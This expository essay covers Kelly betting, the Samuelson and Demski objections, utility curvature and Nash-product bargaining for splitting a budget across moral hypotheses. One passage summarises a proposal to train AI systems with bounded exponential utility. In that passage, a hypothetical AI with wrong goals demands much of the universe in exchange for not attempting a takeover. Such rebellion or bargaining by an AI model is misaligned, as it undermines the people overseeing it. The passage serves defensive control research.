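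The separate aims in the running example resemble a race without cash, because only spending on the right aim counts. A project that does some good under two of the hypotheses would be more like the stock, so the proportional formula would no longer apply directly.

### What the long run guarantees

Kelly compared the proportional gambler only with others who also bet fixed proportions. Breiman extended the comparison to strategies that change with past results. He proved that, if the odds meet a technical condition, no strategy reaches a large enough target sooner on average than Kelly's. He also proved that a strategy falls behind Kelly's without limit if its shortfalls in expected logarithmic growth add up without limit.

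Other results limit how far ahead a rival is likely to get. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* shows that the expected ratio of any rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's is at most 1. According to *The natural mathematics arising in information theory and investment*, the chance that a rival is ever $t$ times ahead is at most $1/t$. In the even-money example, ten straight wins would put the gambler who stakes everything about 165 times ahead, but the chance of that is only about 1 in 165.

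These guarantees can take a long time to matter. After 10 bets, someone who makes the 20% bet each time has a 63% chance of being ahead of someone who never bets. That chance rises to about 82% after 100 bets and 99.9% after 1,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the long run can be "quite long" for risky investments, but that a moderate number of plays is enough when risk is low.

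Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, reports a simulation with 700 bets in a row, each returning \$1.14 per dollar on average. Across 1,000 trials, each starting with \$1,000, the median Kelly bettor finished with about \$17,000, and 166 finished with more than \$100,000. But 13% didn't finish ahead, and the unluckiest had \$18 left. Because of such losses, some investors prefer *fractional Kelly*, which means betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake.

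### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer, but denied that this makes the strategy best for everyone. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, Samuelson (2011) considers people whose utility is a power of wealth, such as its square root. For them, another strategy is better than Kelly's over any number of periods, and Kelly's never becomes a good approximation to it.

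The even-money bet shows how both claims can be true. Someone whose utility is the square root of wealth does best to stake about 38% of their wealth each time, however many bets remain. After 100 bets, the Kelly bettor has about an 82% chance of being ahead of this person. Yet staking 38% gives about 60% more expected utility on the same square-root measure, because the remaining cases include some enormous fortunes. With more bets, the Kelly bettor's chance of being ahead approaches 1, but the gap in expected utility also keeps growing.

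Fight Finance's *Geometric and Arithmetic Averages* gives a more extreme example of Samuelson's. An investor must put everything in one of two assets each period. The risky asset turns a dollar into \$2.70 or \$0.30 with equal probability, while the safer one turns it into \$1.44 or \$0.81. In the long run, money in the risky asset shrinks by about 10% a period and money in the safer one grows by 8%. Someone with square-root utility should still choose the risky asset every time, because the average square root of its payoffs is 1.095, compared with 1.05 for the safer asset.

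That recommendation looks foolish to many people, which may be a reason to doubt that their utility is the square root of wealth. Their reaction doesn't refute Samuelson's argument, which starts from whatever preferences a person has. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), Samuelson grants that the log maximizer will very probably beat someone "who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

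Ziemba defends Kelly betting in practice but calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct. He also cites the economist Harry Markowitz, who thinks it fair to say that one portfolio does better than another "in the long run" if it eventually moves ahead and stays ahead forever. Markowitz adds that an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon needn't choose that portfolio. So both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether a high chance of finishing ahead is a good enough reason to adopt a strategy.

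### The exchange between SimonM and Demski

The same disagreement came up on the online forum LessWrong in 2021, when SimonM's *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* argued that people pay too much attention to the utility function and too little to the fact that bets repeat. In one example, a stock gains 50% or loses 40% with equal probability. Its mean return is positive, but a gain followed by a loss turns \$100 into \$90. Someone who keeps all their money in it will almost certainly lose nearly everything, while someone who keeps 10% in it and rebalances will grow their money. SimonM argued that, in practice, people don't know their own utility functions but do want a strategy they can repeat without risking ruin.

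The researcher Abram Demski replied in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that repeating the bets can't justify Kelly betting. If utility is linear in money and the bets are independent, the expected value of the final bankroll is the product of the expected growth factors. Someone who wants the highest expected total should therefore maximize expected money at every step by staking everything on each favourable bet. They will almost certainly go broke, but by their own standard they have made no mistake. Demski argued that if this seems crazy, it is because the person's utility isn't linear, which is just as true for a single bet.

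A second argument for Kelly betting is based on typical outcomes, and Demski tested it with an example of 100 tosses of a fair coin. Heads returns three times the stake and tails returns nothing. A player who starts with \$100 and stakes half their money each time doubles it on heads and halves it on tails, so they end with \$100 after 50 heads, \$400 after 51 and \$25 after 49. The last two results average \$212.50, and each is almost as likely as the middle one, so planning only for the middle result misses a large gain. Choosing a strategy by its median result can also hide disasters, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst 49% of cases are.

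SimonM also drew on the work of Ole Peters, who prefers to average over time rather than over possible outcomes. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues that when Bernoulli chose a logarithm, he unknowingly replaced average winnings with the growth rate over time. On this view, the logarithm comes from the way wealth multiplies, not from an arbitrary preference. Demski objected that Peters still has to choose what to average. Choosing to average ratios of wealth rather than differences is another way of introducing the logarithm.

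Even a long series of future bets doesn't push some cautious people towards valuing money logarithmically. The economist Jan Mossin had shown that people with certain power utilities, including the kind in Samuelson's counterexample, also choose each bet as if it were their last. Demski had expected a long enough series to make almost any cautious person value money roughly logarithmically, because future bets can change what money is worth now. For example, someone who needs \$5 for a bus has a use for \$2.50 if they can bet it at double or nothing.

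Demski came to think that the arguments for Kelly were weaker than expected, but still called it a decent rule of thumb because people seem to value money roughly logarithmically for other reasons. SimonM agreed with most of the reply and said the aim had been to offer an intuition rather than a proof. Demski's argument about what follows from expected utility is stronger, but SimonM's point about ruin is still useful to someone who faces many compounding bets and can't state their utility function.

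### Comparing horses with value hypotheses

An agent dividing a budget among value hypotheses may not know its utility functions either, so it might want to rely on the growth argument. That argument applies only if the agent's problem matches the horse race closely enough.

| Horse race | Budget divided among values | Same? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a horse wins | Credence in a hypothesis | Yes |
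| Fraction of the bankroll on a horse | Share of the budget for an aim | Yes |
| Odds | How much good a unit achieves | Yes, under log utility |
| Only the winning horse pays | Only spending on the right aim counts | Yes, if aims are separate |
| Winnings fund the next bet | Money is gone once spent | No |
| Each race has a new, independent result | The same hypothesis is right every time | No |
| The gambler sees which horse won | Perhaps nothing reveals the right hypothesis | No |

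If utility is logarithmic, the first four rows are enough for both the proportional formula and Kelly's information theorem to carry over. According to the theorem, research done before spending raises the agent's best expected utility by the mutual information between the findings and the right hypothesis. With credences of 60%, 30% and 10%, learning for certain which hypothesis is right would be worth about 0.90 nats, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 59% of its budget to find out. This holds even for a single division, but it assumes logarithmic utility from the start.

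The growth argument requires the conditions in the last three rows. Kelly lists the ability to reinvest profits as an essential requirement, and describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar each week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return, and will eventually get ahead of anyone who divides it differently. The logarithm was useful in the original problem only because it is, in Kelly's words, "additive in repeated bets".

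Most spending on values is closer to the weekly dollar. Suppose an agent faces 100 separate value questions, each with its own 100 units and the same three credences. The right answers are independent of each other, and value is linear and adds up across the questions. Putting each budget entirely on the most likely hypothesis scores about 6,000 on average, while proportional shares score about 4,600, and concentrating is almost certain to come out ahead. The law of large numbers, which supported proportional bets at the racetrack, therefore supports concentrating each budget here.

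Some settings outside gambling do involve reinvestment. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes biological models that treat a lineage as a gambler and possible environments as horses. Surviving offspring reproduce, so the lineage's gains compound. Similarly, a foundation that invests its endowment before giving it away sees its returns and can reinvest them. Kelly's argument may help the foundation choose among stocks, but it doesn't apply to dividing the proceeds between poverty relief and art, because the foundation gets no money back from relieving poverty, even if poverty turns out to be what matters.

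A new budget every year wouldn't supply the independent rounds either. If poverty relief is what matters this year, it presumably matters next year too. Over ten years, the poverty hypothesis would be right either ten times or not at all, so the fraction of years in which it was right wouldn't approach the agent's 60% credence in it. Kelly's derivation needs that convergence to turn probabilities into a growth rate, so it doesn't apply here. If the first year revealed which hypothesis was right, the agent would spend its whole budget on that aim from then on. Otherwise, it couldn't check its credences against results the way a gambler can after enough races.

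One result about Kelly's strategy applies to a single bet. *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988) shows that the growth-optimal portfolio is also optimal in a single play for many games in which two investors compete. SimonM's post lists a similar property, that no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time. This isn't quite true without randomization. In a single even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, someone who stakes 21% of their money beats someone who stakes Kelly's 20% whenever the bet wins, which is 60% of the time. According to Cover's overview of portfolio theory, each player needs a randomized version of the growth-optimal portfolio, which they can get by first swapping their money for a random amount between zero and twice as much.

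Even with that correction, the result is about a player who wants to finish with more money than an opponent. An agent dividing its budget among poverty, animals and art has no opponent and would gain nothing by randomizing that budget first.

One could put the logarithm into ethics directly. Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* suggests choosing the option with the highest geometric average of utility instead of the highest ordinary average. If each hypothesis's utility is linear in spending, this means maximizing $x_1^{0.6}x_2^{0.3}x_3^{0.1}$, and the best division is again 60, 30 and 10. But this changes the rule for averaging over hypotheses, so it needs its own ethical defence. The growth argument doesn't support proportional shares for a budget that the agent divides only once. The case for them then has to rest on such a defence, on logarithmic returns, or on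 Scott Garrabrant's argument that they are fair to the hypotheses.

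## Choosing how fast returns diminish

If returns aren't logarithmic, the agent can still compute the best shares, but they no longer equal its credences. How much they differ depends on how fast returns diminish.

### The power family

Economists usually describe that speed with one number, the *curvature* $\gamma$, in the utility function

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \;\; (\gamma \neq 1), \qquad u(x) = \ln x \;\; (\gamma = 1).$$

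With resources $x$, the last unit is worth $x^{-\gamma}$, so utility is linear at $\gamma = 0$. Each doubling is worth $2^{1-\gamma}$ times as much as the one before. At $\gamma = 0.5$ that is 1.4 times as much, at $\gamma = 1$ the same, at $\gamma = 2$ half as much, and at $\gamma = 5$ a sixteenth as much.

At the best division the last unit must again be worth the same on every aim, so $p_i x_i^{-\gamma}$ is constant and

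$$x_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\gamma}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\gamma}}\,B.$$

For $\gamma = 2$, the agent divides the budget in proportion to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are 0.775, 0.548 and 0.316. The amounts are about 47, 33 and 19. For $\gamma = 0.5$, it uses the squares of the credences instead, and the amounts are about 78, 20 and 2. For $\gamma = 1$, the exponent is 1, so it uses the credences themselves and the amounts are 60, 30 and 10.

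As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the exponent $1/\gamma$ grows without limit and the share for the most likely hypothesis approaches the whole budget. As $\gamma$ grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the shares approach equal thirds. If $\gamma$ is negative, returns increase, and the agent should put the whole budget on one aim. The shares don't depend on the size of the budget at any $\gamma$, but unless $\gamma = 1$ they depend on whether the agent lists a hypothesis as one entry or splits it into two.

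### Efficiency matters again

Under logarithmic utility, an animal charity that achieves five times as much per unit gets the same share as before. This is a special property of $\gamma = 1$. If a unit spent on aim $i$ produces $a_i$ units of good, and the hypothesis has weight $w_i$, the best amounts satisfy

$$x_i \propto (w_i p_i)^{1/\gamma}\, a_i^{(1-\gamma)/\gamma}.$$

Bleuler and colleagues prove this formula for a gambler, with equal weights and with the odds on each horse in place of $a_i$. The exponent on $a_i$ is positive below $\gamma = 1$ and negative above it. If the animal charity is five times better, the amounts become 44, 55 and 1 at $\gamma = 0.5$, so animals' share rises from 20% to 55%. At $\gamma = 2$ the amounts become 58, 18 and 24, so animals' share falls from 33% to 18%. When returns diminish that fast, a more efficient charity needs less money to get close to meeting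 its aim, and the rest of the money does more good elsewhere.

As $\gamma$ rises, the shares therefore approach equality only when the aims are equally efficient. In general, a very high $\gamma$ equalizes the good produced under each hypothesis, which here means giving about 45 units each to poverty and art and 9 to animals. Bleuler and colleagues find the same strategy, which ignores the probabilities, for a gambler who cares only about the worst case.

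Higher curvature also reduces the effect of weights, but only slowly. Against a single rival with a weight of 1, the hypothesis with 1% credence and a weight of 1,000 would get 99% of the budget at $\gamma = 0.5$, 91% under logarithmic utility and 76% at $\gamma = 2$.

An agent that uses a value other than 1 therefore also has to estimate how much each unit of the budget achieves, on a scale that is comparable across hypotheses.

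### Exponential utility

Another common choice is the exponential function $u(x) = 1 - e^{-\alpha x}$, which starts at 0 and levels off at 1. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly it levels off. The last unit is worth $\alpha e^{-\alpha x}$, so any two aims that receive money satisfy

$$x_i - x_j = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}.$$

The credences thus determine the differences between the amounts, rather than their ratios as in the power family. With $\alpha = 0.01$, poverty should get $\ln 2 / 0.01 \approx 69$ units more than animals, so the amounts are about 85 and 15. Art gets nothing, because its first unit would be worth $0.1\alpha$ in expectation, while the last unit spent on either of the other aims is worth about $0.26\alpha$.

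The budget's size now matters because the curvature of this function at $x$, measured on the same scale as $\gamma$, is $\alpha x$. The function is nearly linear for small amounts and more curved than a logarithm for amounts above $1/\alpha$. With fewer than 69 units, the agent should give everything to poverty, and art gets nothing until the budget exceeds 289. With 1,000 units, the best amounts are about 416, 347 and 237.

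Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends that AI companies try to train their systems to have exponential utility in wealth, with $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar as its main example. The aim is to make it cheap to buy the cooperation of an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals. An AI that valued resources linearly, and thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would want more than half the universe in return for not trying. With exponential utility and $\alpha = 0.01$, it would prefer a 51% chance of being paid \$394 to a 50% chance of getting the universe.

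The paper gives four reasons for choosing this form over the power family:

- Exponential utility has an upper limit, so no prize from rebellion is large enough to outweigh a sufficiently credible payment.
- An agent with this utility accepts the same gambles whether it has \$1 or \$1 million, so it doesn't become bolder as it gets richer.
- Trainers can tell whether a choice fits the intended attitude without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has.
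- An agent that turns down a gamble also turns down any number of independent copies of it, so arguments from the long run give it no reason to abandon its caution.

Power utilities with $\gamma$ above 1 have an upper limit too, but they lack the other three properties.

These reasons concern what an AI would risk for resources of its own, not how it should divide a budget among values. The second property does have a counterpart in the budget problem, though. If others already spend 50 units on each aim, an agent with exponential utility still gives the aims 85, 15 and 0 units, while an agent with logarithmic utility changes its division from 60, 30 and 10 to 83, 17 and 0.

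But a fixed $\alpha$ works poorly for budgets of very different sizes. At $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar, an agent with \$1 million would give each aim almost exactly a third, with a gap of only \$179 between poverty and art. Forethought also warns against combining this utility with the goal of maximizing welfare without other constraints. In one of its examples, an AI with this combination gives up a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of a moderately large loss.

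### What proportional shares cost at other curvatures

An agent may use proportional shares because they are simple, or because it wrongly believes that returns are logarithmic. One way to measure the loss from that mistake is to compare the *certainty equivalents* of different divisions. *Multivariate Rényi divergences characterise betting games with multiple lotteries* (Ducuara, Haapasalo and Takakura, 2026) defines a certainty equivalent as the smallest sure amount that an agent would accept instead of a lottery. In the budget problem, it is the amount that would be just as good as the division if the agent could be certain of spending it on the right aim.

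At $\gamma = 2$, dividing 100 units 60/30/10 is as good as spending 33.3 units on the right aim for certain, while the best division is as good as spending 37.2. In the power family, these certainty equivalents grow in proportion to the budget. Using the 60/30/10 division is therefore as bad as losing $1 - 33.3/37.2$, or about 11%, of the budget and dividing the rest in the best way.

The formula from the logarithmic case also extends to other curvatures. If $q^*$ are the best shares and $q$ the actual ones, it follows from the main theorem of Bleuler and colleagues that

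$$\varepsilon = 1 - e^{-D_\gamma(q^*\|q)}, \qquad D_\gamma(q^*\|q) = \frac{1}{\gamma-1}\ln \sum_i (q_i^*)^{\gamma} q_i^{1-\gamma}.$$

$D_\gamma$ is the *Rényi divergence* of order $\gamma$, which becomes the KL divergence as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

| True utility | Best amounts (poverty / animals / art) | Loss from using 60 / 30 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ($\gamma = 0$) | 100 / 0 / 0 | 23% |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 78 / 20 / 2 | 5% |
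| Logarithmic ($\gamma = 1$) | 60 / 30 / 10 | 0% |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 47 / 33 / 19 | 11% |
| $\gamma = 3$ | 43 / 34 / 23 | 28% |
| $\gamma = 5$ | 39 / 34 / 27 | 50% |
| $\gamma = 10$ | 36 / 34 / 30 | 62% |
| Exponential, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 85 / 15 / 0 | 10% |

Between $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 2$, proportional shares cost at most about a tenth of the budget. At higher values of $\gamma$, the cost comes almost entirely from art, which gets only 10 units. At $\gamma = 5$, moving a unit from poverty to art would gain about 1,300 times as much expected utility as it would lose. As $\gamma$ grows further, the cost approaches 70% of the budget. In the limit only the worst-funded aim matters, and art's 10 units are 70% less than the third of the budget each aim would get from an equal split.

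At $\gamma = 2$, proportional shares are as good as equal shares, whatever the credences. With proportional shares, each hypothesis contributes $p_i \times 1/p_i = 1$ to the sum $\sum_i p_i/q_i$, so with $n$ hypotheses the certainty equivalent is $1/n$ of the budget, the same as for equal shares. Above $\gamma = 2$, proportional shares are worse than equal shares unless the credences are equal.

The loss can be much larger when one credence is very small. With two hypotheses at 99% and 1%, and $\gamma = 5$, dividing the budget in proportion to credence is as bad as losing 95% of it and dividing the rest in the best way. The best division gives the 1% hypothesis more than a quarter of the money. Someone who finds that share absurd has a reason to doubt that $\gamma$ is as high as 5.

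### Where curvature comes from

The function $u_i(x)$ can curve because additional results matter less under the hypothesis or because additional money produces fewer results. For example, the thousandth painting saved may matter less than the first, or every painting may matter equally but later ones cost more to save because the cheap ones run out.

Forethought uses the example of an AI that cares only about paperclips to distinguish diminishing returns in valuing paperclips from diminishing returns in making them. If the AI's utility is linear in paperclips, and each unit of resources makes one more paperclip, its utility is linear in resources. So if the AI is rational and well informed but still cautious about resources, it faces at least one of these kinds of diminishing returns.

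If both sources follow power functions, their curvatures combine simply. Suppose spending $x$ produces $x^{1-r}$ units of good, and the hypothesis values good with curvature $k$. Then

$$1 - \gamma = (1-r)(1-k).$$

For example, if $r = k = 0.5$, then $\gamma$ is 0.75. If the hypothesis values good logarithmically, $\gamma$ is 1 for any $r$, but the hypothesis's utility becomes $(1-r)\ln x$. The factor $1-r$ acts as a weight, so an aim whose returns diminish faster (higher $r$) gets a smaller share.

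The returns to a charity's budget can be close to linear even if each recipient's utility is logarithmic in income. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, assumes logarithmic utility, so doubling anyone's income is worth the same. It calculated that \$34,000 could double one average American's income for a year or, after overheads, the incomes of about 106 people who receive cash from the charity GiveDirectly, which makes the money about 106 times as valuable to the poorer group. As long as there are more people with equally low incomes, GiveDirectly can spend its next \$320 doubling someone else's income, so its returns stay close to linear.

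### Returns to research and grantmaking

The best-developed case for logarithmic returns concerns how resources turn into results in research. Cotton-Barratt considers three orders in which researchers might work on problems. They might take the easiest first. If they knew everything, they would start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to cost, and if they knew nothing, they would work on every problem at once. Real researchers fall between these two extremes of knowledge. All three orders give roughly logarithmic returns over the middle of a field's life, as long as no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest.

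The logarithmic approximation is weakest when people work on everything at once. In Cotton-Barratt's model with 100 problems, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of resources divides the marginal return by only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. Over that range the curvature is about 0.5. With 200 problems, spread over more orders of magnitude, the factor is 1.9 and the curvature is about 0.93. Cotton-Barratt suspects the discrepancy is mostly an artefact, because the model has fewer problems left as work proceeds, while research in most real fields opens up new questions.

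Cotton-Barratt also argues that work on a single problem of unknown difficulty often has roughly logarithmic expected returns, and conjectures that someone who knows the benefits of solving several problems but not their difficulties should fund all of them in proportion to the benefits. This is the weighted version of the proportional rule.

Data on real fields show more clearly that returns diminish than how fast. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares the theory with evidence such as drug approvals. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. That fits $\gamma = 1$ if the relevant total of resources grew a hundredfold, but $\gamma = 2$ if it grew only tenfold. The number of drugs is also an imperfect measure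 of benefit. Approvals per dollar rose modestly after 2010, partly because companies turned to rarer diseases, so the average new drug had fewer eligible patients.

Some evidence suggests that returns do not always diminish. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* (2016) tentatively finds that universities' output shows increasing, constant or decreasing returns to scale depending on the case, and that national research and development tends to show increasing returns. If returns to an aim increased over an agent's whole budget, the agent should concentrate its spending.

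For a grant-maker, $\gamma$ depends on how many good opportunities there are compared with mediocre ones. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* assumes that a funder takes the best opportunities first, and that the total amount of money that can be spent at a cost-effectiveness of $q$ or better is proportional to $q^{-t}$. After the funder has spent $x$, the next opportunity has a cost-effectiveness proportional to $x^{-1/t}$, so $\gamma = 1/t$. Returns are logarithmic if accepting opportunities a tenth as good lets the funder spend ten times as much in total. If the funder can spend a hundred times as much, $\gamma$ is 0.5.

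According to the same post, Open Philanthropy used a value of 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2021, but later described its default assumption for grantmaking as logarithmic. With a curvature of 0.375, the amounts in the running example would be about 86, 13 and 1. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt found logarithmic returns more natural for the difficulty of research breakthroughs, but thought that funding research might be different because there are so many ways to pay for mediocre work. Other funders may also have already taken the best opportunities, leaving ones that are about equally good. The next donor's returns would then diminish more slowly than the formula implies.

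Another comment points out that when $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the formula makes the first bit of spending infinitely valuable if nobody has spent anything yet. So a logarithm can describe real returns only over a limited range, and its behaviour near zero is a poor guide to what the first few units of spending would achieve.

### Kokotajlo's claim about projects

A claim attributed to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo would extend the proportional rule from values to projects. Suppose several projects each have logarithmic returns, nobody knows how valuable each one is, and most of the total impact will come from whichever turns out best. According to the claim, a funder should then give each project a share of the budget equal to the probability that it will be the best, as a first approximation.

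This is false as a general rule. Suppose project A has a 10% chance of being worth $\ln x$ and project B independently has a 1% chance of being worth $10 \ln x$, and otherwise each is worth nothing. Both have an expected value of $0.1 \ln x$, so the best division is an equal split. Under the claim, A would get about 91% of the budget, because A is roughly ten times as likely to be the one that succeeds.

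The correct share is proportional to the probability of success multiplied by the value of success. Kokotajlo's version works when every project would be about equally valuable if it turned out to be the best. The proportional rule for value hypotheses needs the same condition, which here means that the hypotheses have equal weights.

### What studies of risk aversion measure

Economists call $\gamma$ *relative risk aversion* and estimate it from people's behaviour. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) combined 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer it from how consumption moves with the returns on assets. After correction for publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results more often than weak ones, the mean was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

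The mean of 1 matches the logarithm, but it depends on large corrections. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports uncorrected means of 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance, and estimates that publication bias had inflated the typical result about sevenfold. It also warns that its result doesn't justify using logarithmic utility in economic models. Logarithmic utility fixes both how people treat risk and how readily they shift consumption from one year to another, and the evidence puts that readiness to shift consumption at about a third of what the logarithm implies.

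Experiments give lower values. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people in 69 countries, and found a mean curvature of 0.33 for gains. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because the studies attribute part of people's caution to how they treat probabilities rather than to curvature. The method used to elicit choices was the strongest predictor of an estimate. Imai and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent preferences may come from how people process numbers and probabilities.

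These averages do little to determine how to divide the budget in the running example. A curvature of 0.33 gives poverty 89 units and art less than one, while a curvature of 7 gives poverty 37 and art 29.

A more basic reason not to apply these estimates to moral theories is that the studies measure how people treat their own consumption and winnings. Someone can be very cautious about their own income and still think that saving a second life matters as much as saving the first. If a hypothesis counts every life or every animal equally, value rises in proportion to the number helped, so any $\gamma$ above zero has to come from how money turns into results. The estimates could inform the poverty hypothesis, where people's own income is part of what matters, but they have no clear bearing on the value of another great painting.

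### When the curvature is uncertain

The hypotheses may differ in curvature. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 for poverty, 0.5 for animals and 1 for art, and that an extra unit is equally valuable under each hypothesis when its aim already has 10 units. With a budget of 10, the best amounts are about 8 for poverty, 1 for animals and 1 for art. With 100, they are about 23, 68 and 9, and with 1,000 they are about 44, 924 and 32. Animals get most of a large budget because extra money for them loses value most slowly. No fixed set of shares is right for every budget in such a case, so the agent has to recompute them when the budget changes.

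If all the aims share one unknown curvature, the remedy depends on the source of the uncertainty. An agent that is unsure how money turns into results can average the possible curves, since they all measure the same kind of good. Suppose $\gamma$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, and both curves give an extra unit the same value when an aim has 10 units. The agent can then spend its budget in small steps, each time on the aim with the highest average return multiplied by credence. The aims end up with 67, 24 and 9 units. With a budget of 1,000 units, the shares would be 77%, 20% and 3%, almost the same as if $\gamma$ were known to be 0.5, because the flatter curve accounts for most of the value at large amounts.

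Averaging is harder if the agent is unsure how a hypothesis values results, because the agent then needs a scale for comparing different utility functions. The equivalent budget loss avoids part of this problem because it measures every mistake in units of the budget. The table gives this loss for each of five divisions, with the true curvature shown at the top of each column.

| Division | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 5$ |
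|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0% | 22% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 78 / 20 / 2 | 12% | 0% | 11% | 61% | 89% |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 23% | 5% | 0% | 11% | 50% |
| 47 / 33 / 19 | 33% | 14% | 4% | 0% | 11% |
| Equal thirds | 44% | 28% | 18% | 11% | 5% |

Assuming too little curvature is usually worse than assuming too much. Using the shares for $\gamma = 0.5$ when the true value is 2 loses 61%, while the opposite mistake loses 14%. An agent that considers 0.5, 1 and 2 equally likely should therefore divide its budget slightly more equally than in proportion to its credences. A division of 54/32/14, which is best for $\gamma = 1.3$, loses about 4% on average over those three values and 8% at worst, compared with 5% and 11% for proportional shares. If the agent also considers $\gamma = 5$ plausible, 47/33/19 is safer than either division, and it loses more than 14% only if returns are close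 to linear.

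## Treating the hypotheses as parties with a claim to the budget

An agent that can't settle how fast returns diminish may still have a reason to divide its 100 units 60/30/10. It can imagine that each hypothesis has a representative in a negotiation, with influence in proportion to the agent's credence. A fair settlement would give something to every representative, even if returns didn't diminish at all. This argument for proportional shares doesn't require any hypothesis to have logarithmic utility.

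### The Nash product

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash studied people who can all gain from an agreement, compared with what happens if they fail to agree. Kaczmarek and colleagues list the four conditions Nash placed on a good agreement:

- Changing the units of one person's utility makes no difference.
- No available alternative is better for one person and at least as good for everyone else.
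- People in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that they wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the option with the largest product of gains. An option that gives two people gains of 4 each has a product of 16, so it beats one that gives them gains of 2 and 6, which has a product of 12, even though both total 8.

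With credences of 60%, 30% and 10%, the agent can imagine ten equal representatives, six for poverty, three for animals and one for art. If $g_i$ is the gain under hypothesis $i$, the product of the ten gains is $g_1^6\,g_2^3\,g_3$. Taking the tenth root doesn't change which option scores highest, and it turns the exponents into the credences. In general, the agent maximizes

$$N = \prod_i (u_i - d_i)^{p_i},$$

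where $u_i$ is the option's utility according to hypothesis $i$ and $d_i$ is the utility of that hypothesis's *zero point*, the outcome from which the agent measures gains. This is the *Nash product*, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine as a rule for moral uncertainty. Its logarithm is

$$\ln N = \sum_i p_i \ln (u_i - d_i).$$

The logarithm of $N$ rises whenever $N$ does, so the same option maximizes both. The agent again maximizes a credence-weighted sum of logarithms, but now the logarithm comes from the rule for settling between the hypotheses, so each hypothesis's own utility can be linear in money.

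If the agent splits one hypothesis into two identical copies and divides its credence between them, the chosen division stays the same, because $g^a g^b = g^{a+b}$. Rescaling a hypothesis's utilities doesn't change it either. When the agent averaged linear utilities, counting each unit for animals as three moved the whole budget to animals. Here the same change multiplies the Nash product of every division by $3^{0.3}$, about 1.39, so their ranking stays the same.

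The rule therefore doesn't need a common scale for comparing moral theories. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd, 2022) argues that no such scale exists, using the example of a theory that values total happiness and one that values average happiness. Suppose the population grows from 6 to 24 billion while average happiness halves. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the stakes are 12 billion times higher on the total view. Giving average happiness much more weight causes the reverse problem in other cases, such as adding a billion people while lowering average happiness by 0.1%.

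The drawback is that the rule can't respond to real differences in stakes between hypotheses, if there are any. If the agent moves its 30% credence from the animal hypothesis to one on which the options rank the same but everything matters a hundred times more, the share for animals stays at 30%. Lloyd accepts this kind of result because he denies that comparing stakes across hypotheses is meaningful.

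### Splitting the pot

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the Nash product to James, the donor who is torn between poverty relief and animal welfare. They call the case "splitting the pot". Suppose he has 60% credence in a theory that favours poverty relief and 40% in one that favours animals, and that neither theory has diminishing returns. Each theory's zero point is the worst outcome James could choose by its own standards, which is that all the money goes to the other cause. If he gives a fraction $\lambda$ to poverty, the gains are proportional to $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so he maximizes

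$$0.6 \ln \lambda + 0.4 \ln (1-\lambda).$$

The derivative is zero when $0.6/\lambda = 0.4/(1-\lambda)$, which gives $\lambda = 0.6$. For any pair of credences, the same calculation gives each hypothesis a share of the budget equal to its credence.

The theories can also assign some value to each other's causes. On each of Jane's two theories, for example, a dollar for the favoured cause is worth five times a dollar for the other. If she gives $d$ per cent to deworming, choiceworthiness is $100 + 4d$ on the theory that favours it, in which she has 60% credence, and $500 - 4d$ on the other. The minimum on each theory is 100, so the gains over that minimum are $4d$ and $4(100-d)$. The best $d$ is 60, whereas averaging the theories gave everything to deworming.

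In the running example with linear utilities, the two rules rank the divisions very differently.

| Division (poverty / animals / art) | Expected choiceworthiness | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 53 | 36.7 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 46 | 40.7 |
| Equal thirds | 33.3 | 33.3 |

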